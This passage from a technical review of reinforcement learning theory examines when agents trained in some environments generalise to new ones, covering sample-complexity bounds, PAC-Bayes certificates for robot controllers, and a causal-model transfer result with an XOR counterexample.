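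Theorem 2 relates the plan's return to the number of environments sampled. If the return estimates in step 3 are accurate to within β and the algorithm samples n = (H²/ε²)·log(2H|A|/δ) environments per step, then with probability at least 1 − δ the plan's average return is within ε + 3αH + 3βH of the best possible. This n is polynomial in H and 1/ε, but it can be large. For H = 100, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 9 million, and the algorithm draws a new sample at each of the 100 steps, for a total of about 900 million environments.

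The bound does not include ξ(r), the size of the reward differences. Rewards can differ by any amount between environments, provided that the same policy is nearly optimal in all of them.

The other error terms are more restrictive. If α and β are both 0.001 and H is 100, they add 0.6 to the permitted loss, out of a maximum return of 1. Malik and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the loss growing with β, up to a logarithmic factor, and leave open whether the same is true of α. The theorem also guarantees only average return. They describe the theorem as a preliminary result in a toy setting, and conclude that the exact condition for efficient generalisation lies between Weak and Strong Proximity.

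### What practice in the test environment can fix

If the agent can practise after deployment, it can discover which environment it is in. Training should then help because the agent learns what to expect. To find out how much training helps in the best case, Ye and colleagues compared an agent that knows the exact distribution of environments with one that knows only the number of test episodes, K.

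Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a simple family of environments with one state and one step per episode, in which each action has an unknown average reward between 0 and 1. The distribution can favour some environments heavily, but its density must be continuous and positive everywhere, so every environment in the family remains possible. As K grows without limit, the informed agent's regret is at least 1/16 of the uninformed agent's. Perfect training can therefore reduce long-run regret by a factor of at most 16, and Ye and colleagues conjecture that the true factor may be close to 1.

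Knowing the distribution gives an agent a fixed amount of information, but the information it needs to keep regret low grows with the number of episodes. In the first episode, an agent that knows the distribution has an advantage over one that can only guess. After a million episodes, both have learned most of what they know from the test environment itself. The theorem does not limit the benefit over a fixed number of episodes, and the early advantage may be all that matters for a robot that gets ten attempts.

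The result also does not cover a short list of clearly different environments. For example, the two-door robot with a memory makes at most one mistake, however long it runs. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) studies this case with M candidate environments that the agent knows exactly. Any two candidates differ noticeably in at least one state and action, so the agent can tell them apart by testing there. Even so, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to M, and with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The agent may have to rule out 1,000 candidates more or less one at a time.

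More structure makes the search much shorter. If each test can eliminate half of the remaining candidates, ten tests are enough for 1,024 environments. Mutti and Tamar also consider families in which a few policies are enough to identify any environment in the family. In their example, an agent exploring unknown terrain in the dark can light a torch before choosing a direction. These assumptions concern how quickly the agent can detect differences between environments, whereas Weak Proximity concerns how small those differences are.

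Even small differences between environments can be a problem when the agent needs high accuracy. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent with data from a source environment whose transitions differ from the test environment's by at most α in total variation. It proves that in the worst case the agent still needs on the order of H³SA/ε² samples from the test environment, the same as if it had no source data. This holds for α as small as 48ε/H², which is about 0.0001 when H = 100 and ε = 0.02.

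A policy copied from such a source would already be quite good, by the simulation lemma. The agent needs many samples to close the small remaining gap, because it doesn't know where the two environments differ and has to check everywhere. Qu and colleagues show that the agent can save samples if it knows that every transition distribution is either unchanged or different by at least β. It can then stop testing a state-action pair once it has ruled out a difference of that size.

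Another way to soften the negative results is to transfer exploration policies instead of the finished policy. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) note that solving a task may require very precise movements, but gathering useful data about it does not. They train a set of exploration policies in a simulator and use them to collect data in the real environment. They prove that this method needs only a polynomial amount of real-world experience, while copying the simulator's best policy or learning without a simulator would in some cases need exponentially more.

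The proof assumes that transitions are low-rank, meaning that a limited number of features determine all the next-state probabilities. It also assumes that the agent can reach every direction in that feature space in the simulator. Wagenmaker and colleagues state that the lower bounds of Malik and colleagues do not apply under these assumptions. In a 2024 test with a real robot arm pushing a puck, their method succeeded in all six trials and direct transfer succeeded in none.

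### Information missing from the training data

In the lower bounds so far, the agent knows which training environment it is in. Removing that information adds a separate difficulty. Wang and colleagues prove that data pooled from several environments without environment labels are indistinguishable from data collected in one "average" environment. Standard offline methods then find the best policy for that average environment, which is not a real one.

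In one example, two environments offer three actions. In the records, two actions always earn 1, because the data collectors took each of them only where it worked. The third action appears to earn nothing. A policy learned from the pooled records chooses between the first two and averages 0 across the environments, whereas always choosing the third would average 0.5.

The problem remains when the agent can act in the environments instead of learning from recorded data. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) proves that when an agent faces one of M environments in each training episode without being told which, learning a near-optimal policy can take on the order of (SA/M)^M/ε² episodes. With 20 states (S) and 5 actions (A), the factor (SA/M)^M is 3.2 million for five environments and 10 billion for ten. The hard example used in the proof has deterministic transitions, so the difficulty does not come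 from randomness in how the environment responds to actions.

Training can also miss states that matter in the test environment. In a hard example from *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024), the test environment can lead to a bad state that the agent never visits in training. Every algorithm then loses a fixed amount per episode, however long it trains, because it gets no training data on what to do there. *ORVIT* (2025) calls this an "information deficit" and notes that earlier methods generally avoided it by making extra assumptions about the environment. A generative model would solve this problem by placing the agent in the missing state, but it would not solve the tree example, where the agent can reach every state but has too many states to search.

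### How much the worst cases say about practice

Each of these lower bounds proves that at least one difficult family exists, but none estimates how common such families are. The tree requires an enormous number of wings that match perfectly except for one, and features that give no hint of where the exception is. In a real building, an agent might find that useful rooms are near the entrance or that similar corridors lead to similar places.

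Research on single environments gives a reason for caution about worst-case results, because environments used in practice can be much easier. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove that with three actions and 100-step episodes, some deterministic environment takes any algorithm more than 10⁴⁹ steps to solve. They also examined 155 deterministic environments based on Atari games, Procgen levels and grid worlds. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that explores at random, found an optimal policy in 95 of them within 5 million steps.

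In about two-thirds of the 155 environments, the agent could act optimally by estimating how well purely random play would do after each action and choosing the action with the highest estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues trained and tested each agent in the same environment, so their results do not measure generalisation, but they do show that ordinary benchmarks contain hints that worst-case constructions leave out. The tree has no such hints at its early forks, where random play earns the same average reward whichever way the robot turns.

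Some recent guarantees assume that such abrupt cases do not occur. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that any policy's return changes by at most L times the distance between two tasks. The resulting bound tightens as the training tasks get closer to the test task. A larger model can reduce only the training error in this bound, so it cannot make up for a lack of nearby training tasks. According to the paper, the assumption may fail when tasks differ by abrupt structural changes. If the distance between two environments in the tree is their largest reward difference, 0.034, then L must be at least 29. The bound then allows a loss of 1, all the reward the robot could earn.

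Based on their impossibility result, Ye and colleagues recommend training in an environment close to the target, rather than in a diverse collection, when large losses are unacceptable and the agent can't practise at test time. Under the 1/H threshold, "close" can be a strict requirement. If transitions are identical and returns are at most 1, the simulation lemma guarantees a loss below 0.1 over 1,000 steps only when rewards agree to within 0.00005 at every step. Environments that differ by more may still share a good policy, but similarity alone doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it.

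## Guarantees for average performance over a distribution of environments

An agent that can't identify its environment may be unable to match the best policy for each one, but it can still try to match the single policy that performs best on average. This weaker aim assumes that the training and test environments are drawn independently from one probability distribution, but they don't have to resemble each other.

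### How many training environments are enough

A policy's mean return over N randomly drawn environments is an estimate of its average return over the whole distribution. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of this estimate being off by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2Nt²). With 1,000 environments, the probability of an error above 0.05 is at most 1.4%.

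That holds for a policy fixed in advance. A learner picks the policy with the best training average, and with enough candidates, some poor policy will score well by luck. With M candidates, the probability that at least one estimate is badly wrong is at most M times the bound for a single policy, so N has to grow with log M. For infinitely many policies, the argument uses a finite set of representatives. The covering number 𝒩 is the smallest number of representatives such that every policy chooses actions with nearly the same probabilities as one of them.

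Ye and colleagues turn this argument into an algorithm called OMERM (optimistic model-based empirical risk minimisation):

1. Sample N environments and keep separate estimates of the transitions and rewards in each.
2. Add a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, so that the agent has a reason to try them.
3. Find the single policy with the highest average estimated value across all N environments.
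4. Run it for one episode in each environment, update the estimates and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, output one of the policies used so far, chosen at random.

If N is of order log(𝒩)/ε², then with probability at least 2/3 the output's average return is within ε of the best single policy's. Repeated runs can raise that probability. When no return exceeds 1, the constants in the proof give about 72·log(12𝒩)/ε² environments.

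On the nine-square floor with H = 10, dividing rewards by 10 makes the maximum return 1. There are 4⁹⁰ deterministic policies, and at least one achieves the best possible average, since a policy that knows the step number gains nothing from randomness here. Setting 𝒩 = 4⁹⁰ and ε = 0.1 gives about 916,000 floors. For a finite list of policies, Hoeffding's inequality reduces this to about 57,000. The same calculation for a list of 100 policies gives about 3,200, so a list about 10⁵² times longer needs only about 18 times as many floors.

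OMERM also needs on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes in each environment, or about 3.2 million per floor before constants and logarithms. Because this requirement grows with the number of states, the result doesn't contradict the tree construction of Malik and colleagues, which has exponentially many states.

Step 3 can itself be hard to compute. Backward induction doesn't solve it, because the best action on a square depends on which environments the robot is likely to be in, given that it reached that square, and that depends on its earlier actions. Ye and colleagues assume a planning procedure that finds the policy, or suggest gradient descent for policies with adjustable parameters.

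### Using training to shorten practice

If the agent can practise in the test environment, it can aim for the best policy there. Ye and colleagues' second algorithm, PCE (policy collection-elimination), uses training to prepare a short list of policies to try. It samples environments, learns a near-optimal policy for each and evaluates every policy in every sampled environment. It then adds policies to the list, starting with those that work in the most environments, until the list contains a near-optimal policy for nearly every sampled environment. The list also records the return each policy should earn.

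In the test environment, the agent runs the policy with the highest listed return. If the policy's average return there differs from the listed value by more than chance would explain, the agent deletes that policy and tries the next. Suppose the top policy is listed at 0.9. If the agent averages 0.4, it soon switches to the next policy. If it averages 0.9, it keeps the policy and has probably lost little by doing so, because no remaining policy has a higher listed return.

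The expected regret over K test episodes is at most of order

√(C(D)·K·log²K) + C(D),

where D is the distribution of environments. C(D) is the smallest number of environments whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − 1/√K. PCE can ignore the rest because they have a total probability of at most 1/√K. Even if the agent failed in all K episodes whenever it met one of them, this would add only √K to the expected regret.

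For K = 10,000, the listed environments must cover 99% of the probability. If 20 floor plans cover that much, C(D) is 20 and √(C(D)·K) is about 447, even if there are thousands of rare plans. For learning the nine-square floor from scratch, the comparable figure is √(SAHK), or about 1,900. These figures omit constants and logarithms, and log K alone is about 9, so they show how the bounds scale but don't predict the actual regret. Training takes on the order of C(D)·K environments, here 200,000.

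Ye and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, there is a distribution on which its regret is at least of order √(C(D)·K), or K if that is smaller. Their earlier result was that even perfect knowledge of the distribution reduces regret by at most a constant factor. That result applies as K grows without limit, whereas PCE helps at a fixed K.

C(D) can overstate the difficulty because it counts environments rather than policies. A thousand equally likely floors with the same best route and the same return would give a C(D) of nearly 1,000, although one policy would be enough for all of them.

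### Learning from records

OMERM and PCE act in the training environments. Wang and colleagues instead consider an agent that has only a fixed set of records from n environments. They measure its zero-shot gap, the average return of the best single policy minus that of the agent's policy.

The agent needs to know which records came from which environment, because unlabelled records look as if they came from one average environment. Its transition probabilities are

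P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ p(c)·μ(c, s, a)·P(c, s′ | s, a) / Σ p(c)·μ(c, s, a),

where both sums run over environments c, and μ(c, s, a) is how often the records from environment c contain action a in state s. Wang and colleagues suggest that this averaging explains why simple imitation has sometimes generalised better than offline reinforcement learning in experiments. Imitation copies the recorded choices without estimating what they are worth.

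When the data are labelled by environment, PERM (pessimistic empirical risk minimisation) can evaluate each policy separately in each environment. It subtracts a margin from its estimates where data are scarce, then chooses the policy with the highest average. OMERM instead adds a bonus where data are scarce, because it can collect more data and correct an estimate that is too high, whereas PERM has only a fixed dataset.

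With probability at least 1 − δ, PERM's zero-shot gap is at most

7·√(2·log(6𝒩/δ)/n) + (2/n)·Σ u(i).

Here u(i) is the total uncertainty along the best single policy's path in environment i. The uncertainty term shrinks with better records of the places on that path. The square-root term shrinks only with more environments, so a million records from three buildings won't help much. It applies to returns of at most 1, and must be multiplied by H for returns of up to H. For the 4⁹⁰ policies above and δ = 0.05, reducing the square-root term to 0.05 takes about 5 million floors.

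PERM has to maintain a separate model for every environment. A second algorithm, PPPO (pessimistic proximal policy optimisation), avoids this by going through the environments one at a time. In each, it makes actions with high estimated values more likely, and at the end it outputs one of the resulting policies at random. Wang and colleagues give a similar bound for PPPO, in which the square-root term becomes 10·√(H²·log(A)/n), which does not depend on the number of states or policies.

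An example with two equally likely buildings shows that this bound can't hold for every family. In building A, the robot always ends up in a hall where left earns 0.4 and right earns 0. In building B, it can take a side door that earns 1, or enter the hall, where left earns 0 and right earns 1. The best single policy takes the side door whenever it exists and goes left in the hall, which averages (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. PPPO adds up the hall's action values from both buildings, even though the best policy never enters the hall in building B. The total is 1 for right and 0.4 for left, so PPPO chooses right, and the robot averages about 0.5 however many buildings and records it has.

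The example is a problem for the guarantee, but PPPO may still work well in practice. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* reports that this approach clearly outperformed earlier offline methods on Procgen.

### Certifying one particular policy

The guarantees so far compare a policy with the best available one, which may be poor. Someone deploying a robot may care more about how often it will succeed. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) computes an upper limit on a policy's expected cost in new environments, where a cost of 0 means success and 1 means failure.

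Before seeing any training environments, the designer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies, known as the prior. Training produces a new distribution P, and the robot draws its policy from P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments, the expected cost in a new environment is at most

average training cost + √([KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)]/(2N)).

KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/P₀) over policies drawn from P. It measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. The formula contains neither the number of states nor a covering number, so it can apply to a neural network that acts on camera images.

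Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 50 policies and training settles on one of them. The divergence is then log 50, or about 3.9. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the certified cost is the training cost plus 0.08. With N = 10,000, the added term falls to 0.026. Majumdar and colleagues minimise the certified cost during training, then report a somewhat tighter version of it.

The method was tested on a 75-gram drone that had to fly for five seconds among cylindrical obstacles and land safely. After training in 1,000 simulated environments, the drone had a certified success rate of at least 88.6%, with 99% confidence. In real flights among new obstacles, it succeeded 18 times out of 20. This agrees with the certificate but is weak evidence for it, since 18 successes in 20 flights are compatible with any true success rate from about 68% to 99%.

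The ground vehicle simulations are a stronger check because they use 100,000 test environments. With 100 training environments, the certified success rate was 82.2% and the measured rate was 91.3%. With 10,000 training environments, the rates were 90.4% and 91.7%, so the gap between them shrank from 9.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

A guarantee certified in simulation doesn't strictly apply to a real robot. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) certified a success rate of 88.8% for a box-pushing policy. On a real arm, the policy succeeded in 80.0%, 86.7% and 93.3% of trials in three sets of 15. The combined rate of 86.7% could be below the certified rate by chance, but Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and slightly different dynamics contributed.

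Two recent papers extend these certificates to systems with unknown dynamics. *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2026) derives a computable limit on cost for linear systems, and a learning method based on that limit. *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) covers a finite set of controllers for nonlinear systems. Its method needs independent recorded trajectories for each controller, but the designer doesn't have to observe the system's parameters or the disturbances acting on it.

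Despite the similar name, *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) certifies a policy's return only in the environment that produced the data, not in new environments. Its bound handles the dependence between successive steps of a trajectory.

### What a good average can hide

A policy can be the best on average because it gives up on a small part of the family. Suppose 98% of floors are ordinary and 2% have a ramp. A fast policy earns 0.95 on ordinary floors and nothing on floors with a ramp. A careful policy earns 0.92 on both. Their averages are

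fast: 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.931

careful: 0.92.

The fast policy has the higher average, so if these are the only two candidates, its sub-optimality is zero by this standard. Training on more environments would make the learner more likely to choose it. But if a company installed the robot with this policy in 1,000 buildings, it would fail completely in about 20 of them, and would keep failing there without further learning.

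A certificate has the same limitation. A certified success rate of 88.6% could mean that a drone fails in 11.4% of flights in every environment, or that it always fails in 11.4% of environments and never in the others. These two cases call for different remedies.

### When test environments come from another distribution

Suppose the company expands to a city where 30% of floors have a ramp. The fast policy's average falls to 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, while the careful policy still earns 0.92. Their ranking has reversed, although neither policy has changed. The guarantees of Ye and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues don't cover this case, and both papers leave it to future work. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, likewise argues that whether a PAC-Bayes guarantee is meaningful depends on how the data were generated.

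Majumdar and colleagues offer a certificate that allows for a limited change. The designer specifies a number B, and the certificate holds for every test distribution whose KL divergence from the training distribution is at most B. If c is the expected cost in training environments, the expected cost in test environments is at most the largest c′ that satisfies

c′·log(c′/c) + (1 − c′)·log((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ B.

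For the fast policy, c = 1 − 0.931 = 0.069. The change from 2% to 30% ramps has a divergence of 0.577, which gives c′ of about 0.46. The guaranteed average return is therefore about 0.54, while the actual average return is 0.665. The guarantee is lower because it has to hold for every change with the same divergence.

In the experiment, the average radius of the obstacles was 11 centimetres larger in the test environments than in the training environments. With 5,000 training environments, the certified success rate was 80.3% and the measured rate was about 91.8%. Without the change in radius, the certified rate was 93.0% and the measured rate was 94.6%. The measured rate fell by less than three percentage points, so most of the 12.7-point drop in the certified rate came from the allowance for possible changes.

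The designer has to choose B in advance, and can't tell from the training environments alone how different the test environments will be. KL divergence is also infinite if the test distribution includes any environment that had zero probability in training. If no training floor could have a ramp, this certificate would be useless even if only 1% of floors in the new city had one.

*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. This distance can stay finite even when the test environments are entirely new. But the method assumes that a small change in its inputs causes at most a proportionate change in the loss. A doorway one centimetre too narrow for the robot would break this assumption, because a tiny change in width can turn success into complete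 failure. The computable version of the method also applies to linear systems.

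## A guarantee for every environment and every reward: learning the shared causal model

Mutti and colleagues set a strict standard, requiring a guarantee that covers every reward function in every environment of an infinite family, rather than one about average return. They give a "partially positive" answer to whether an agent can meet it, because their guarantee includes an error that more data cannot remove.

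### Splitting the transition model

The result depends on what the environments have in common, which the nine-square floor can illustrate. Two features, the robot's row and column, describe its state, and each has three possible values. Suppose one motor moves the robot between rows and another moves it between columns. Each motor can run forwards, run backwards or stay off, and each slips independently with probability 0.1. The next row then depends only on the current row and the row motor, and the next column only on the current column and the column motor.

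Mutti and colleagues represent these dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from each current feature to every next-state feature that depends on it. Each environment has its own graph. If one side of a floor is oily, for example, the row motor slips more in some columns, so that floor's graph has an extra arrow from the current column to the next row. The shared causal structure, G, contains only the arrows that appear in every environment's graph.

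They then write the transition model of environment i as

P(i)(Y | X) = P(G)(Y | X) · F(i)(Y | X),

where X stands for the current state and action features and Y for the next-state features. P(G) is the causal transition model. It uses only the shared arrows, and it is a product with one factor for each next-state feature. For the robot, these factors are the probability of the next row given the current row and row motor, and the probability of the next column given the current column and column motor. F(i) corrects for whatever is special about environment i. If the shared slip rate is 0.1 but the row motor slips at a rate of 0.15 on one floor, F(i) is 1.5 for slipping and about 0.94 for moving.

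"Causal" has an unusual meaning here, since an arrow counts as causal only if all the environments share it. Oil causes wheels to slip, but its arrow does not count because that arrow is absent on other floors. An earlier version was titled *Invariance Discovery for Systematic Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the idea more directly.

### What the environments must have in common

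The split alone puts no limit on the family, because F(i) could contain everything. The limits come from four structural assumptions.

Sparseness means that each next-state feature has at most Z arrows pointing to it in G, which come from features called its parents. On the floor, Z = 2. With 9 squares and 9 motor settings, a full table needs a separate distribution for each of the 81 combinations. The sparse model needs only 18 distributions, because each of the two next-state features has 9 combinations of parent values.

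The second assumption, λ-sufficiency, requires P(G) to be within an L1 distance λ of every environment's transition model, at every state and action. If the row motor's slip rate varies between 0.05 and 0.15 from floor to floor, then λ = 0.1. A single unusual square can set λ for the whole family. For example, if only some floors have a wall between two squares, moving between those squares succeeds with probability 0 on floors with the wall and 0.9 on the others. Any shared model is then at least 0.9 away from the transition model of one kind of floor. A family of buildings with different layouts therefore has a large λ, unless the features describe the layout.

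Diversity means that the arrows common to the M training environments are exactly those common to the whole family. If all the training floors were oily on the same side, the agent would treat the oil as universal. This can easily happen by chance. For a rough estimate, suppose seven arrows each appear independently on half of all floors. With three randomly chosen training floors, each arrow has a 1/8 chance of appearing on all three, so there is a 61% chance that at least one of the seven does. With eight floors, the chance that at least one appears on all of them falls to about 3%. If an arrow is missing from only 1% of floors, it takes about 300 random floors to have a 95% chance of including one without it.

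Evenness means that F(i) averages to 1 over the training environments, so their peculiarities cancel out. For example, floors with slip rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 are even around a shared rate of 0.1, but replacing the 0.05 floor with a second 0.15 floor would make the set uneven. Mutti and colleagues assume the training set is diverse and even by design, and leave finding such a set to future work.

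In their survey *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) warn that causal assumptions often cannot be tested with the available data. This warning applies to λ-sufficiency and diversity, which are partly assumptions about environments the agent has never visited.

The theorem also needs several things that are not about shared structure:

- The agent receives the features directly and does not have to extract them from camera images.
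- It has a generative model of each training environment.
- A planning oracle computes an optimal policy for any transition model and reward function.
- The test environment's own transition model also splits into one factor per next-state feature, with at most 2Z parents each.

### From samples to a plan

The algorithm has four steps:

1. In each training environment, sample transitions from states and actions chosen uniformly at random. Test each current feature against each next-state feature for statistical independence, and draw an arrow if the test finds a dependence.
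2. Keep only the arrows that appear in all M graphs.
3. Sample from a mixture of the training environments. For each next-state feature and each combination of its parents' values, count how often each outcome follows.
4. Multiply the estimated probabilities to get a transition model. Given a reward function, plan as if this were the test environment's transition model.

In the floor example, step 1 takes eight tests per environment, one for each pairing of the four current features with the two next-state features. The agent does not have to work out which way an arrow points, because only the present can affect the future. Finding the graph also takes relatively few samples. The number needed per environment to detect dependencies above a fixed strength grows in proportion to n, the number of values each feature can take, and only logarithmically with the number of features, but the bound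 for estimating the probabilities in step 3 grows as n^(3Z+1).

Step 4 uses no information about the test environment apart from the reward function. For a given reward, the robot therefore follows the same policy on every floor, and it does not update its model if the wheels slip more than expected.

### The size of the guarantee

Theorem 4.3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's sub-optimality is at most

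2λH³·d_S·n^(2Z+1) + ε,

where d_S is the number of state features. Ignoring logarithms, the algorithm needs on the order of

M·H⁶·d_S³·Z²·n^(5Z+3)/ε²

samples. More samples can make ε as small as desired, but they do not affect the other term.

For the nine-square floor, H = 10, d_S = 2, n = 3 and Z = 2. With M = 3 training floors, the formulas give

error term: 2λ × 10³ × 2 × 3⁵ = 972,000λ

samples: 3 × 10⁶ × 2³ × 2² × 3¹³/ε² ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁴/ε², before constants.

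The largest possible return is 10, so the guarantee is informative only if λ is below about 0.00001. If the floors differed only in the row motor's slip rate, each floor's rate would have to be within about 0.000005 of the shared rate. A simulator producing a million samples per second would need almost five years to generate enough samples for ε = 1.

The simulation lemma gives a much smaller error under the same λ-sufficiency assumption. If the agent knows P(G) exactly and plans with it, its loss in any environment of the family is at most

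λH(H − 1)/2 = 45λ.

This is 21,600 times smaller than the theorem's error term. Part of the difference arises because the proof bounds the error in future returns by a term that grows with H², then sums that bound over all H steps. Another factor, n^(2Z), comes from converting errors at uniformly sampled states into errors at the states a policy visits. The conversion is unnecessary for this term because λ-sufficiency already holds at every state.

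The same change reduces the number of samples. The proof requires an estimate of P(G) that is accurate to ε/(2H³n^(Z+1)), or ε/54,000 on the floor, while the simulation lemma requires only ε/45. The paper's own bound for estimating P(G) to accuracy ε′ is of order M·d_S³·Z²·n^(3Z+1)/ε′². Setting ε′ = ε/45 gives

3 × 2³ × 2² × 3⁷ × 45²/ε² ≈ 4.3 × 10⁸/ε².

This is still a large number, but it is about 360,000 times smaller than the theorem's.

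### How much of the error is unavoidable

Mutti and colleagues call their error term unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate of P(G) does not fully describe each environment. A milder version of the two-door problem shows that some error is unavoidable. The robot chooses a door on its first step. One room gives a reward of 1 on each of the remaining H − 1 steps, and the other gives no reward. In the shared model, either door leads to the rewarding room with probability 1/2. In environment A, the left door leads there with probability 1/2 + λ/2 and the right door with probability 1/2 − λ/2. In environment B, these probabilities are swapped. Both environments are exactly λ away from the shared model.

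Choosing the worse door costs λ(H − 1). As in the original problem, any policy's losses in the two environments add up to this full cost, so at least one of them is

λ(H − 1)/2 or more,

which is 4.5λ for H = 10.

Repeating the choice at every step raises this lower limit. Suppose the robot stands on a square that gives a reward of 1 per step and must press one of two buttons each time. In the first environment, the left button is safe and the right button drops the robot into a pit with probability λ, ending its rewards. In the second, the buttons are swapped. In the shared model, each button has probability λ/2 of dropping the robot into the pit. For λ = 0.01 and H = 10, a robot that always presses left loses nothing in the first environment and 0.438 in the second. No policy has a smaller total loss across the two, so every policy loses at least 0.219, or about 22λ, in one of them.

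For λ = 0.01 over ten steps, the unavoidable loss in the worst case is between 0.219 and 0.45, the upper limit given by the simulation lemma. The theorem's error term is 9,720. Mutti and colleagues do not prove that a term this large is unavoidable, and the simulation lemma shows that it can be avoided.

### What a single training environment already provides

λ-sufficiency is strong enough to give a guarantee without any causal structure. Every environment is within λ of P(G), so any two environments are within 2λ of each other. An agent that learns one training environment perfectly can therefore plan with that model anywhere in the family, and by the simulation lemma it loses at most

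2λ × H(H − 1)/2 = 90λ.

A generative model makes learning this one environment straightforward. The agent can estimate the distribution over the 9 next squares for each of the 81 state-action combinations. The concentration inequality that Mutti and colleagues use shows that about 2 × 9/ε′² samples per combination, times a logarithm, give an L1 error of at most ε′. With ε′ = ε/45, the total is

81 × 18 × 45²/ε² ≈ 3 million/ε².

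The resulting policy is within 90λ + ε of optimal for every reward function and every floor in the family. This calculation doesn't use sparseness, diversity, evenness or the factored form of the test environment, and it needs far fewer samples than the theorem does.

The causal structure becomes valuable when there are many features. With 30 three-valued state features, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ states. With the same two motors, the full-table method would need about 1.5 × 10³³/ε² samples. The theorem's formula, with Z still equal to 2, gives about 5 × 10¹⁷/ε². Both sample counts are impractical, but the theorem's grows only with the cube of the number of features, while the full table's grows exponentially.

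Planning would still be a problem with 30 features, because the theorem doesn't count the computation used by the planning oracle. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that exact planning with factored models is intractable in general, although approximate methods exist.

### Exploring every environment separately

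Mutti and colleagues compare their method with reward-free exploration of each environment in a family of U. Jin and colleagues' lower bound for U environments, counted in samples instead of episodes, is of order U·H³S²A/ε². For this comparison, Mutti and colleagues state that the shared-model method without state features needs on the order of M·H⁶S⁴A²/ε² samples.

For the nine-square floor with nine motor settings, separate exploration needs at least 729,000·U/ε² samples, and the shared model with three training floors needs 1.6 × 10¹²/ε². The shared model therefore needs fewer samples only if the family has more than about 2.2 million floors. This break-even point uses a lower bound for separate exploration, which known algorithms may not reach. Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of H⁶S²A/ε² samples per environment, which moves the break-even point to about 2,200 floors.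 Both break-even points leave out constants and logarithms.

Separate exploration has no λ error and doesn't require a generative model, but the agent has to explore the test environment itself, so this approach can't cover an infinite family. Mutti and colleagues leave open whether their method's additional factors of S, A and H are necessary. The single-environment calculation gives a partial answer. Under λ-sufficiency and with a generative model, on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² samples are enough, with an error of λH(H − 1) instead of their 2λSAH³.

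### A switch that the independence tests miss

Step 1 of the algorithm tests one current feature at a time, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. For example, pressing a lamp's button turns the lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. Let X1 be 1 if the lamp is on, X2 be 1 if the robot presses the button, and Y be 1 if the lamp is on at the next step. Then Y = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

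The algorithm samples both inputs uniformly, so

P(Y = 1 | X1 = 0) = P(X2 = 1) = 1/2

P(Y = 1 | X1 = 1) = P(X2 = 0) = 1/2.

Knowing whether the lamp is on does not help predict its next state unless the robot also knows whether it will press the button. By the same calculation, Y is independent of X2 alone. Both variables pass the independence test however many samples the agent collects, so the algorithm draws no arrows, and the learned model gives each of the lamp's two possible next states probability 1/2. In reality, one of them has probability 1, so the model's L1 error is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

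Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step that begins with the lamp on, the lamp starts off, and H = 10. Pressing the button on the first step and never again earns 9. The learned model predicts a return of 4.5 for every policy, so the planner may choose one that never presses the button, which actually earns 0.

If every environment in the family has the same lamp, then Z = 2 and λ = 0, the training set is diverse and even, and the theorem would limit the loss to ε. The proof fails at a lemma about weak arrows, which assumes that if a feature has little effect on Y by itself, removing its arrow changes the model very little. If "dependence" in the paper means only pairwise dependence, the shared graph has no arrows, and the problem appears instead in λ, which becomes 1.

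The theorem therefore needs a further condition. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data usually assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) uses XOR as a standard example of how this assumption fails. It proposes a weaker condition under which a variable may be independent of each neighbour alone, but must depend on one or two variables taken together. Testing X1 and X2 jointly against Y would reveal the connection. In the paper's general setting, when each pair of variables is independent, such a test cannot show which of the three variables is the effect. Here, Y must be the effect because it comes last in time.

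Testing features in pairs can also miss dependencies. If Y is the XOR of three uniform inputs, Y is still independent of any two of them taken together. In general, the agent would have to test sets of up to Z features, and the number of such sets grows quickly with Z.

With the generative model, the robot could also keep the lamp's current state fixed and compare what happens when it presses the button and when it does not. Or it could sample the inputs unevenly. If each input equals 1 in 60% of samples, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.6 when X1 = 0 and 0.4 when X1 = 1, a difference that a pairwise test can detect.

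Marx and colleagues explain that, for some common classes of model, exact failures of faithfulness have probability zero if the model's parameters come from a continuous distribution. But they also cite evidence that apparent violations are surprisingly frequent in finite samples. The probability-zero argument also offers little reassurance about objects that people have designed, such as push-button switches.

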